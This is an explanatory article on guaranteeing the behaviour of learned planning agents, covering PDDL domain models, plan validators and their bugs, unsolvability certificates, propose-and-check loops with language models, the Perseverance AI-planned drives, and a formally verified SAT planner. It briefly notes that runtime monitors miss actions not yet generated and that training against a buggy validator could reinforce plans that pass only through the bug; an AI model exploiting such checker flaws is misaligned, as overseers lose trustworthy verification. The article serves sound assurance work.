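# What verified symbolic planners teach about guaranteeing the behavior of learned agents

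## Planners, constraint solvers, learned agents and what a guarantee says

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. A symbolic planner does this by searching an explicit, written model of the available actions. Planners and related systems have long made decisions where mistakes can have serious consequences. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, describes how the Remote Agent, software with a planner on board, took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X advises pilots using a table computed in advance, and railway engineers run solvers on data describing tracks and signals. Such systems could not be allowed to operate on trust alone, so engineers developed ways to show that they do what they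 should.

In many newer systems, a trained neural network, often a language model, picks the actions. Nobody wrote a model of actions for it, and we can't simply read one off its weights. Whether an older method still works depends on whether it has to examine the model of actions, the program that searches that model, or only the resulting plan.

### A rover and its planner

Take an imaginary rover with a robotic arm. It can stow the arm, unstow it, take a sample and drive, and it must not drive with the arm out. Planning researchers usually write such things down in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file holds the domain model, which lists the facts that can be true or false and gives each action its preconditions (what must hold beforehand) and its effects (what changes):

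```
(define (domain rover)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :negative-preconditions)
  (:types place)
  (:predicates (at ?p - place) (path ?a ?b - place)
               (rock ?p - place) (arm-stowed) (have-sample))
  (:action stow-arm
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (not (arm-stowed))
    :effect (arm-stowed))
  (:action unstow-arm
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (arm-stowed)
    :effect (not (arm-stowed)))
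  (:action take-sample
    :parameters (?p - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?p) (rock ?p) (not (arm-stowed)))
    :effect (have-sample))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?a ?b - place)
    :precondition (and (at ?a) (path ?a ?b) (arm-stowed))
    :effect (and (not (at ?a)) (at ?b))))
```

Names that start with a question mark stand for objects. A second file supplies the objects, the initial state and the goal:

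```
(define (problem fetch)
  (:domain rover)
  (:objects base ridge - place)
  (:init (at base) (path base ridge) (path ridge base)
         (rock ridge) (arm-stowed))
  (:goal (and (have-sample) (at base))))
```

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment; any fact not in the set counts as false. The rest of the definitions are short, and Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, set them out exactly. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains every fact the precondition requires and none that it forbids. Carrying out the action removes the facts it makes false, Eff⁻(*a*), and adds the facts it makes true, Eff⁺(*a*), which gives the next state:

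*s*′ = (*s* \ Eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ Eff⁺(*a*)

A plan is valid if every action is applicable in the state where its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. This one is valid:

1. drive base ridge
2. unstow-arm
3. take-sample ridge
4. stow-arm
5. drive ridge base

Without step 4 the plan fails, because (arm-stowed) is false when the second drive comes up.

The planner finds such a sequence by search. The paths and the rock never change, so the state depends only on the rover's position, the arm and the sample, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. A search that works outward from the start, one action at a time, reaches the goal at the seventh state and returns the five steps above. Without the fact (path ridge base), the search runs out of states after six without reaching the goal, and the planner can then report that no plan exists.

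Serious tasks are far too large for this. In the benchmark from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), some tasks involve stacking up to 477 blocks, with plans of more than 1,000 steps. Planners use a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, to explore the most promising states first.

The rule about the arm is a simplification, and every domain model contains simplifications like it. *Opportunity's Arm in 'Hover-Stow' Position* (2006), a note from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), reports that in January 2006 the team of the real Mars rover Opportunity began to keep its arm in a half-raised "hover-stow" position on short drives over smooth ground. A model with a single yes-or-no fact for the arm cannot represent that position.

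### Solvers, policies and agents

A constraint solver, by contrast, looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions all at once. Suppose the rover must fit a drive, a sampling session and a radio call into one-hour slots at 9, 10 and 11. The drive has to come before the sampling, and the relay satellite is overhead only at 10. The solver puts the call at 10, which rules out that slot for the other two and leaves the drive at 9 and the sampling at 11. If sampling must also start before 11, no assignment works, and the solver reports that. Real solvers handle very many variables in the same way. They try a value, follow its consequences and back up when they reach a contradiction. A planning problem can be put in this form by using a variable for every fact at every step. If asked for a four-step plan for the rover, a solver would report that there is none.

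A plan is a fixed list of actions, while a policy maps each situation to an action and so also covers situations the plan never visits. The rover's policy can be written as a table with six rows, since two of the eight states already satisfy the goal. If the rover starts at base with its arm out, the five-step plan fails immediately, but the table has a row for that state, with the action of stowing the arm. A learned policy replaces the table with a neural network whose weights come from training. The network has no rows to read, so the only way to find out what it does in a situation is to run it there or analyze it mathematically.

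Language-model agents are learned policies that act through tools. Willison (2025), in *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines such an agent as one that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model itself only produces text, some of which requests an action. An ordinary program around it, the harness, executes the request and feeds the result back, and the model then produces its next request. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) accordingly defines the agent as a policy over histories, which maps all calls and observations so far to the next call. The agent is not given the true state automatically, so it has to make a call to find out, for example, whether the arm is out.

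Learned agents often act without first checking the state of the world. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave models tasks in ordinary language while a hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was applicable, and any inapplicable action ended the attempt. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a whole plan in advance. No configuration solved more than 40% when acting step by step, even though an agent could always have retrieved the task, planned in advance and then executed the plan. Agents changed the world much more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended because the agent violated a precondition. The four models tested included small, older ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents.

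Those do much better, at least when they get the PDDL files directly. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new competition-style tasks, while the strongest classical planner solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when every meaningful name was replaced by a random string. The reason to check learned agents is therefore that nothing in their construction rules out an invalid plan, not that they are bad at planning.

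### Sound and complete

A program can be built to be sound, meaning that it never returns or accepts a wrong answer, and complete, meaning that it finds an answer whenever one exists. Either property is easy to get alone. A planner that never returns a plan is sound, and one that prints every possible sequence of actions, valid or not, is complete in a useless sense because any correct plan is among them. A search that respects all preconditions and eventually visits every reachable state has both properties, provided that there are finitely many states. For the richest versions of PDDL, no algorithm can decide every task, so completeness is impossible.

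*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that is sound but not guaranteed to be complete. For each domain, a language model wrote a Python program that picks an action in each state. A wrapper around the program replaced any inapplicable choice with a random applicable one, and returned a plan only when the goal had been reached. Every plan returned is therefore valid, however bad the program is, but the planner may fail to find a plan when one exists. It solved all 90 test problems in six of the ten domains and none in two others.

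With a limit of half an hour per problem, the incomplete method solved 563 of 900 problems, slightly more than the 557 solved by LAMA, a well-known planner that is both sound and complete. When Chen and colleagues restored completeness by putting their programs inside a full search, the total fell to 424. A completeness proof doesn't limit how long a planner takes, so a complete planner can still fail to find a plan in time. Soundness holds however long the planner takes, which is why most safety arguments rely on it. But a sound planner may still return no plan in time for an aircraft that needs an escape maneuver immediately.

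A planner or agent can also answer that no plan exists, and that answer can be false. Planners that search exhaustively can justify it. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognized an impossible task in fewer than 10% of attempts.

Domain models can also be sound or complete. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) calls a model sound relative to a reference, such as a true description of the machine, if the reference allows every transition the model allows, and complete if the model allows every transition the reference allows. A model that requires a fully stowed arm is sound for Opportunity after 2006 but incomplete, since it forbids some safe drives. Removing the precondition would allow those drives, but it would also allow the ones that wreck the arm, so the model would no longer be sound. A cautious engineer who is unsure whether a precondition is needed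 keeps it and accepts losing some safe drives.

### Three ways to combine a network with a checkable program

In the first arrangement, the network writes the domain model and a planner uses it to find a plan. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) uses a language model to draft PDDL actions from a description in ordinary language and repair them one at a time. Standard planners then try to solve a sample problem with these actions. If they fail, several instances of the language model debate the error report and feed their conclusions into another round. The repairs target faults such as using two names for one fact, "tile-clear" and "tile-free", so that an action requires a condition that nothing ever makes true.

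A failed search is a good sign that a model is too strict, but it doesn't reveal a model that is too loose. If the network omits (arm-stowed) from the precondition of drive, the planner quickly returns a four-step plan that drives home with the arm out, and that plan is valid under the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL had the right meaning. Newer language models may well do better, but a planner cannot check whether a translation has the right meaning.

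In the second arrangement, the network generates a candidate plan, a set of external critics checks it, and their objections go into the next prompt. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) gave this loop its usual name, LLM-Modulo. The arrangement has held up well, although the title's claim that LLMs can't plan has not. As *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains, soundness comes from the critics, while completeness depends on whether the network can generate every candidate that might be needed.

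Something similar has already happened on Mars. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, its model Claude wrote the commands for a route of about 400 meters that the Perseverance rover followed on December 8 and 10, 2025. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes how engineers first ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. This is a looser check than running a program that applies the definition of a valid plan, because it shows only that the commands work for the simulated rover on the simulated ground.

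In the third arrangement, the network acts under a monitor, a program in or beside the harness that checks each action just before it happens. This suits agents that make up their plan as they go, but Dantas and colleagues note that a monitor cannot check actions the agent has not generated yet. For example, if there is no path back from the ridge, a monitor that only blocks driving with the arm out will let the rover drive there with its arm stowed, and the rover will be stuck.

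### What a guarantee says

A program controls only the commands it sends to a robot arm. Whether those commands keep the arm from breaking also depends on latches, sensors and rocks. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) built a method around this gap between what a program controls and what it is meant to achieve, using a zoo turnstile as their example. The zoo requires that entries never exceed payments. The computer can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, but not people entering. It can only lock and unlock the barrier, so it can't make anyone pay. Even if it locks the barrier at the right times, showing that nobody gets in free also requires facts about the turnstile: nobody enters without pushing first, and a locked barrier doesn't move.

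A requirement is what people want to be true, in their own words; a specification is a version in a formal language that a machine can check. For a specification that a program is to meet directly, Jackson and Zave add that it should mention only what the program can detect, constrain only what the program controls, and never depend on the future. A guarantee then has the form of a conditional:

environment assumptions ∧ program meets its specification ⇒ requirement holds

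For the rover, the specification might be that the program never sends a drive command unless the arm sensor reads "stowed". The assumptions are that the sensor is right and that a stowed arm survives the bumps. If the latch wears out, the arm can snap even though the program meets its specification. This does not make the guarantee false, because it applies only when the assumptions hold.

Course slides by Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) at the University of Waterloo add a check that the assumptions and the specification don't contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction, including any safety requirement. The slides list three possible repairs when the argument fails: requiring more of the program, assuming more about the world and showing that the assumption is justified, or asking the customer to accept a weaker requirement.

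Computer-checked proofs also guarantee behavior only under stated conditions. Stein and colleagues had a language model write general planning programs, along with proofs that the programs solve every task that meets certain conditions in a given domain. The proof checker Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 domains. In a domain where each spanner can tighten only one nut, one condition is that there are at least as many spanners as nuts.

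Between what people want and what a planner-driven machine does there are several places where the argument can give way:

| Link | What has to be true | How it could break for the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | People have asked for what they actually want | Nobody mentions that the rover must not drive in the dark |
| Specification | The formal statement means the same as the requirement | It demands a stowed arm when a drive starts, not throughout |
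| Domain model | Preconditions and effects match the machine and the ground | The drive action lacks its arm precondition |
| Planner | The program returns only plans that are valid under the model | A bug in the search skips a precondition |
| Plan | This particular plan is valid and meets the specification | Step 4 is missing |
| Execution | Software and hardware carry out the plan as written | The wheels turn before the arm has finished stowing |

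Each assurance technique secures one or two of these links and assumes the others hold. For example, checking a plan against the domain model catches the missing step 4, whatever produced the plan, but can't reveal that the model lacks a precondition. When a learned agent acts alone, some of the links are hard to identify, because a single set of weights serves as both domain model and planner, and the agent often chooses one call at a time without producing a complete plan.

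## Checking each plan before it is carried out

A plan validator takes a domain model, a problem and a plan, and steps through the plan in simulation. Starting from the initial state, it tests each action's preconditions against the current state. If one fails, it stops with an error. Otherwise, it applies the action's effects to get the next state. After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds. The validator never searches, so its work grows with the length of the plan, not the number of possible states. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator domain, which a validator can check with 1,729 rounds of the same small test.

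Suppose the validator gets the rover plan without its stow-arm step. The paths and the rock never change, so the last column leaves them out:

| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | at base, arm stowed |
| 1 | drive base ridge | at base, path exists, arm stowed: all hold | at ridge, arm stowed |
| 2 | unstow-arm | arm stowed: holds | at ridge |
| 3 | take-sample ridge | at ridge, rock there, arm not stowed: all hold | at ridge, have sample |
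| 4 | drive ridge base | at ridge, path exists: hold; arm stowed: fails | none, the check stops |

The output is the number of the failing step and the unmet precondition, (arm-stowed). If the plan instead stowed the arm after sampling and then ended, every action would be applicable, but the goal test would fail because the rover would still be at the ridge. Knowing which failure occurred is helpful because a missing last step is usually easier to repair than an illegal step in the middle.

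### Bugs in the validators

It is safer to trust a validator than a planner because a validator is much smaller and simpler, but it is still written by hand and can contain bugs. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports bugs in two established validators, VAL and INVAL. VAL, which most planning competitions use, is written in C++, and its optimizations make it hard to see whether the code matches the definition of PDDL. INVAL, written by Patrik Haslum in Common Lisp, follows the definition more closely but runs much more slowly.

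The worst bug made VAL accept invalid plans by sometimes treating two different facts as the same. If an action needed (P OA OB) and the state contained only (P O AOB), VAL counted the precondition as met. This probably happened because both facts become POAOB when their names are joined without spaces. For a rover with places called a, ab and ba, VAL could treat a path from a to ba as a path from ab to a.

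The other bugs affected completeness. VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan if one of its actions had no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 of the 1,374 competition plans that INVAL accepted. INVAL ran forever on some domains with circular type definitions. Apart from the crashes, none of the bugs showed up on the competition benchmarks, so a good record on a large standard test set was weak evidence that the validator was sound. Abdulaziz and Lammich reported the bugs to the maintainers, and current versions may no longer have them.

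They also built their own validator and proved it correct in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. They first defined what a valid plan is. Because this definition never has to run, it can use ordinary mathematics and stay short enough for a person to read closely. By their rough count, it takes about 50 lines, compared with 163 for the corresponding code in INVAL and 224 in VAL. To catch mistakes in the definition, they proved several properties that should follow if it is right, for example that a well-typed plan never leads to a state with undeclared facts.

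Next they turned the definition into a program in small steps. One step replaced a mathematical relation between types with a depth-first search and another replaced abstract sets with balanced trees, each with a proof that the answer stays the same. The result is a program, check_plan, and a theorem about it, for every problem *P* and plan *π*:

check_plan(*P*, *π*) accepts ⇔ *P* is well-formed and *π* is valid for *P*

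Read from left to right, this is soundness: the program accepts only valid plans. Read from right to left, it rules out false rejections.

The proof does not cover some parts, including the parser that reads the PDDL files and the small command-line program that passes them on and prints the answer. If the parser lost a "not" from a precondition, even a correct check_plan would check the wrong problem. The definitions and proofs are public in *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (2020), so anyone with Isabelle can rerun them.

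Proving the validator correct did not make it much slower. On plans from a competition domain about rovers, the verified validator's slowest check took 0.116 seconds, against 0.088 for VAL and 0.856 for INVAL. In its hardest domain, the verified validator needed up to 5 seconds and INVAL up to 50. VAL stayed under 0.7 seconds there but crashed on 13 of the 50 plans. For comparison, Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than its unverified counterpart.

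### Actions that take time

Real actions have durations and can overlap, but the 2018 validator did not model time. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extended it to the part of PDDL that represents time. A timed action can have conditions that must hold at its start, at its end, or throughout its duration.

The rover needs that last kind. Say a drive lasts from minute 0 to minute 40, and the plan also unstows the arm from minute 30 to minute 35. The plan is valid if the model requires a stowed arm only when the drive starts, but not if it requires one throughout. The drive contains infinitely many moments, so to check the second requirement the validator lists the times at which some action starts or ends, here 0, 30, 35 and 40. Nothing changes between two neighboring times, so one test covers the whole gap. The arm is unstowed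 from minute 30 to minute 35, so the test for that gap fails and the validator rejects the plan.

Actions that start or end at the same instant need one more test. Neither of two such actions may add or remove a fact that the other requires, and neither may add a fact that the other removes, because the outcome would then depend on which action came first.

VAL handles timed plans too, but it requires the user to set a minimum gap between interfering actions, and it rejects good plans if that gap is too large. Abdulaziz and Koller avoid the setting by computing with exact fractions. On plans from domains of the 2014 planning competition, their validator always gave the same verdict as VAL. It was consistently slower but never took more than a second, a delay that hardly matters for a plan that takes hours to carry out.

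### Checking the answer that no plan exists

An agent that returns a plan gives people something to check. One that answers "this cannot be done" doesn't, and simulating a few failed plans shows nothing about all the plans nobody tried. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, point out that the first competition for detecting unsolvable tasks had to discourage guessing with a penalty: a planner that wrongly called a task unsolvable was out of the running for that domain. They proposed a certificate to replace the trust. It is a set *S* of states with three properties:

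1. The initial state is in *S*.
2. No goal state is in *S*.
3. Every action that is applicable in a state of *S* leads to a state that is also in *S*.

A plan would have to start in *S*, and every step would keep it there, so it could never reach a goal. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, a box that touches the outer wall can slide along it but never come off. If the box has to end up in the middle of the room, the set of all states with the box on that wall is a certificate, and it takes one line to describe even if it contains millions of states.

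If there is no path back from the ridge, the rover's task has a certificate of unsolvability. The certificate is the set of six states in which the rover is at the ridge or has no sample. This set contains the initial state but not the goal, which is to have the sample at base. Stowing or unstowing the arm changes neither the rover's location nor whether it has a sample. Sampling is possible only at the ridge and leaves the rover there. Driving out ends at the ridge, and driving back is impossible without a path. So no action leads out of the set, and the task is unsolvable.

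Such a set exists exactly when there is no plan, because the set of all states reachable from the start then qualifies. That set can be extremely large, so Eriksson and colleagues write sets as logical formulas in forms that a computer can reason about quickly. For each action, the checker tests whether taking it in a state that satisfies the formula always leads to a state that also satisfies it. This takes time polynomial in the size of the certificate, but some tasks may have no small certificate in these forms.

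How often this works in practice depends on the planner. In *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert had the planner Fast Downward write certificates as it searched. With one heuristic, it found 212 tasks unsolvable and produced certificates for 136 of them within its limits of 30 minutes and 2 gigabytes. The separate checker confirmed 123 of those within four hours. With another heuristic, the planner found 223 tasks unsolvable and produced 191 certificates, of which the checker confirmed 155. Every certificate that the checker finished checking was correct. However, this early implementation left about 42% of the "unsolvable" answers with the first heuristic, and 30% with the second, without a checked certificate.

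Later work applies the same idea to related questions. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) adds the accumulated cost to each state, so that a certificate can show that no plan costs less than some bound. With a cost of 1 per action and a bound of 5, such a certificate would prove that the rover's five-step plan is as short as possible. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) covers timed plans. Verified programs translate the problem for a fast, unverified model checker, then check the certificate it produces.

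Learned agents could benefit from certificates like these because they are bad at noticing that a task is impossible. The models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues missed most impossible tasks, though they wrongly gave up in only one of 1,440 attempts at solvable ones. On impossible tasks, agents acting step by step mostly carried on until they violated a precondition. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models and longer reasoning improved judgments about single actions but hardly improved judgments about whether a goal is reachable. The largest models in that study had 27 billion parameters, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used older models without long reasoning, so frontier models may be much better at this. Even if an agent were usually right when it called a task impossible, its user couldn't tell whether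 a particular answer was correct without a certificate.

A language model could also propose the set *S*, since the checker needs only the set and not the search that led to it. The certificate then proves only that the task is impossible in the domain model. Extra preconditions in the domain model are safe when checking whether a plan will work, but they can make a feasible task look impossible. For example, if the domain model forbids every drive with a half-raised arm, a valid certificate may show that, in the model, the rover cannot reach a rock it could in fact reach. The domain model should therefore be sound for checking plans and complete for proving impossibility.

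### A language model proposes, a validator rejects

Whether a plan is valid doesn't depend on where it came from, so plan validation works unchanged for learned agents, provided that there is a domain model and the agent commits to a whole plan before acting. The LLM-Modulo loop is based on this. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, the language model guesses plans, translates them into the format a critic needs, and helps people fill in incomplete specifications.

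A second call to the same language model is a poor way to check a plan. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had a model review each of its own proposed actions, the share of attempts at solvable tasks that ended in a violated precondition fell only from 67% to 66%, while the share that ran out of budget rose from 0.6% to 15%. The reviewer could add little because it saw the same history as the actor and could not query the state.

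With a sound validator, a mediocre planner can become useful through repetition. If each try independently has probability *p* of being valid, the chance of getting at least one valid plan in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a 30% chance per try, five tries succeed with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, and ten with probability 0.97.

Real tries aren't independent, mostly because some tasks are harder for a given model than others. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never. Its average is still 30%, but five tries now solve only about 49% of tasks, and no number of tries solves more than half. Whenever difficulty varies, the average overestimates how many tasks repeated tries will solve, because extra tries go mostly to the tasks where they help least.

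Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, ran such a loop with three sizes of an open reasoning model on 500 tasks. After each failure the model received the validator's error message, for up to three rounds. This should beat blind repetition, yet all three models did worse than independent tries would have done:

| Model size (parameters) | One try | Three independent tries (calculated) | Three rounds with feedback |
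|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.4% | 28% | 13.6% |
| 14 billion | 54.8% | 91% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion | 82.8% | 99.5% | 92.6% |

One reason is that a model may repeat a mistake, such as moving a block that still has another block on top, no matter how often the validator reports it.

None of this affects soundness. If the validator accepts only valid plans, then whatever comes out of the loop is valid, whether the tries were independent, identical or deliberately misleading. Repetition does, however, put much more weight on the validator being right. Suppose a faulty validator accepts a fraction *q* of invalid plans and the loop runs until something passes. The share of accepted plans that are invalid is

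(1 − *p*)*q* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose a validator accepts every valid plan but also accepts 1% of invalid ones. If 30% of the proposed plans are valid, about 2% of the accepted plans will be invalid. On a hard task where only 1% of proposals are valid, about half of the accepted plans will be invalid. Training a model with the validator's answer as its reward could make this worse, because training reinforces whatever passes, including plans that pass because of a bug. A correctness proof for the validator, like that of Abdulaziz and Lammich, is therefore more valuable when the plans come from a language model than when they come from a conventional planner, whose plans are usually valid.

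### Checking while the model is still reasoning

Xu and colleagues also moved the check forward, into the reasoning itself. Their program, SafeInferCom, watches for words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which reasoning models tend to produce when they change direction. At such a point it pauses the model, and on a temporary copy of the model's state it asks for the plan implied by the reasoning so far. VAL checks this plan and the copy is thrown away. What happens next depends on the result:

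- If the plan is valid, generation stops and this plan is the answer.
- If it is executable but doesn't reach the goal, the model continues undisturbed.
- If an action is inapplicable, the error message goes into the model's context.
- If the same kind of error turns up at three checks in a row, the model gets an instruction to rethink its whole approach.

Stopping early mattered because models sometimes find a valid plan and then abandon it. In an elevator domain, the 32-billion-parameter model had produced a valid plan at some point in 84% of its failed attempts. It was also slow to detect errors, revising fewer than 37% of its inapplicable plans by the next check.

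With these checks, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 78.2% of tasks in a single pass, up from 54.8%. Combining the checks with the three-round loop used fewer tokens than the loop alone and raised the model's score to 90.8%, and the largest model's to 98.4%. The smallest model still reached only 19.6%. A validator can only reject bad plans, so the model still has to produce good ones. By comparison, Fast Downward solved all 500 tasks.

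The step that extracts a plan from unfinished reasoning is imperfect, matching human readings of that reasoning at 87.5% of 128 sampled points. These errors don't threaten soundness, because VAL checks the same plan that the system returns. A bad extraction can only waste time or trigger a misplaced correction. Xu and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to the task description they supply. It doesn't cover gaps in that description or errors in perception or physical execution.

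The approach is more attractive where no ready-made planner exists, because it is often much easier to write a program that recognizes a good plan than one that finds it. In VirtualHome, a simulated household, Xu and colleagues could build a validator on top of the simulator but had no equivalent planner. The 14-billion-parameter model completed 20% of tasks in one try and 69% with both kinds of checking, though it generated more than six times as much output.

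### How well frontier models plan unaided

Propose-and-check loops matter less if the first proposal is nearly always valid, and on some tasks it now is. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested seven models on 4-by-4 sliding puzzles, some with blocked cells. The models had to give the complete list of moves in one response, without tools or feedback. The main set had 320 boards, with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each solved all 960 trials, and all 240 on a separate set that needed 50 or 60 moves. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 802 of the 960, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 538. When these smaller models failed, their moves were usually all legal but did not end at the goal.

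The strongest models' plans were valid but wasteful. Astra's plans exceeded the shortest possible length by an average of about 8 moves in the main set and about 71 in the harder one, and only 27% of its main-set plans were as short as possible. Validation doesn't detect waste, so a user who cares about fuel or time needs either a limit on it in the specification or a certificate that the plan is optimal.

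A perfect score on 960 trials is also weaker than a guarantee. If the trials were independent, a model that fails one trial in 400 would still pass all 960 about 9% of the time. The trials also covered only boards whose shortest solution never moves a tile further from its place.

Results on other planning tasks are more uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the classical planners overall in the benchmark of Corrêa and colleagues, but its results varied widely between domains. It solved all 45 nut-tightening tasks, where no classical planner solved more than 38, but only 16 of 45 planetary rover tasks, where the older planner LAMA solved 34. The planners could solve some tasks within seconds on a single processor core. On PlanBench, an older and generally easier benchmark, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without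 a planner. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but scored 100% on three of the four datasets when it wrote PDDL for a planner to solve.

The reliability of an unaided model depends heavily on the model and the domain, and we can't yet tell from the task alone which plan will be bad. A validator usually takes less than a second to run, so there is little reason to skip it wherever a domain model exists.

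### The Perseverance drives

No PDDL model describes the surface of Mars in enough detail for driving, so the engineers who let Claude plan two drives for the Perseverance rover had to check its work in other ways. According to JPL, these were the first drives on another world planned by an AI, and the rover covered 210 meters on December 8, 2025 and 246 meters on December 10. Claude used orbital images and terrain slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and to lay out a continuous path with waypoints, fixed points where the rover starts new instructions.

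The engineers ran the commands through the rover's digital twin and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route.

A single simulated drive provides less assurance than a single run in plan validation. PDDL models like the imaginary rover's are deterministic, but wheels on real sand slip by amounts that nobody can predict exactly, so a simulated drive shows only one possible outcome. Perseverance had some protection against this uncertainty because its own navigation system steers around obstacles between waypoints.

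People also checked the route and made minor changes. At one point it passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers had pictures from the ground that Claude had not seen. These showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had. A checker with only the orbital images would have had no reason to object to Claude's version.

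## Proving a planner correct for every input

A validator can reject a bad plan, but it cannot catch a bug that makes a planner report "no plan" for a solvable task. Requiring the planner to give a certificate of unsolvability would catch the bug, but some unsolvable tasks may have no certificate short enough to use. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2023), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, point out that every unsolvable task could have a short certificate only if the complexity classes NP and PSPACE were equal, which few theorists believe.

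The alternative is to prove once that the planner is correct for every task it could receive. The proof can include completeness, so that a "no plan" answer can be trusted as much as a plan.

### A planning problem as a formula

Abdulaziz and Kurz chose a planner that leaves the search to a SAT solver, a constraint solver for formulas whose variables are all true or false. The planner sets a maximum number of steps, called the horizon, and writes a formula that can be made true exactly when a plan exists within that horizon. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, the planner reads the plan off them. If there are none, the planner raises the horizon and tries again.

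The formula has a variable for every fact at every moment and one for every action at every step. Four of the rover's facts can change and it has five possible actions, so a horizon of 5 needs 4 × 6 + 5 × 5 = 49 variables. Six kinds of rules connect them:

| Rule | Example for the rover | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | at-base₀ ∧ arm-stowed₀ ∧ ¬have-sample₀ | The plan starts from the given situation |
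| Goal | at-base₅ ∧ have-sample₅ | The plan ends where it should |
| Preconditions | drive-home₄ → arm-stowed₄ | No action happens before it is possible |
| Effects | unstow-arm₁ → ¬arm-stowed₂ | Actions change what they are meant to change |
| Frame | (¬arm-stowed₃ ∧ arm-stowed₄) → stow-arm₃ | Nothing changes without an action |
| Interference | ¬drive-out₁ ∨ ¬unstow-arm₁ | Actions in the same step cannot disturb each other |

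The solver may put several actions into one step, which keeps the formula small. The interference rules forbid this when one action destroys something another needs.

A mistake in any of these rules would cause a specific error in the planner. Without the frame rules, the solver could make arm-stowed true at moment 4 without any action that stows the arm, and the planner would return the familiar bad plan in which the rover never stows its arm. An extra interference rule would make the solver miss plans that work.

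No two neighboring actions in the rover's plan can share a step, so no values satisfy the formula for a horizon of 4. This rules out only plans of up to four steps. To rule out plans of every length, the planner also needs an upper limit on the length of a shortest plan. The rover has eight possible states and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so seven steps are always enough. With 40 yes-or-no facts, the same argument gives a limit of about a trillion steps. Better methods for computing the limit exist, and Abdulaziz and Kurz used one in their tests.

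### What the proof covers

In the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, they proved two statements for every problem in the planner's input format and every horizon *h*:

- **Soundness:** any values that satisfy the formula translate back into a valid plan.
- **Completeness:** if the problem has a plan of at most *h* actions, some values satisfy the formula.

The correctness proof follows the method used to verify compilers, which splits the work into a chain of small translations. The input file becomes an abstract planning problem, then a problem with only true-or-false facts, then a formula, and finally the lists of integers that SAT solvers read. Each translation has its own theorem in both directions, and together these theorems prove the whole chain correct. The soundness proof for the formula is by induction on the horizon. It relies on the interference rules, which ensure that the actions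 within a step don't disturb each other, so the planner can list them in any order.

While writing the proof, Abdulaziz and Kurz also discovered that one translation works only if no action has conditional effects, meaning effects that occur in some states and not in others. The theorems therefore exclude such actions.

The SAT solver is not verified and doesn't have to be. When it returns values, the verified decoder tests them against the formula before producing a plan. When it reports that no values satisfy the formula, it must also write a certificate, which a separate verified program checks. These checks catch any wrong answer from the solver, but it can still run out of time or memory.

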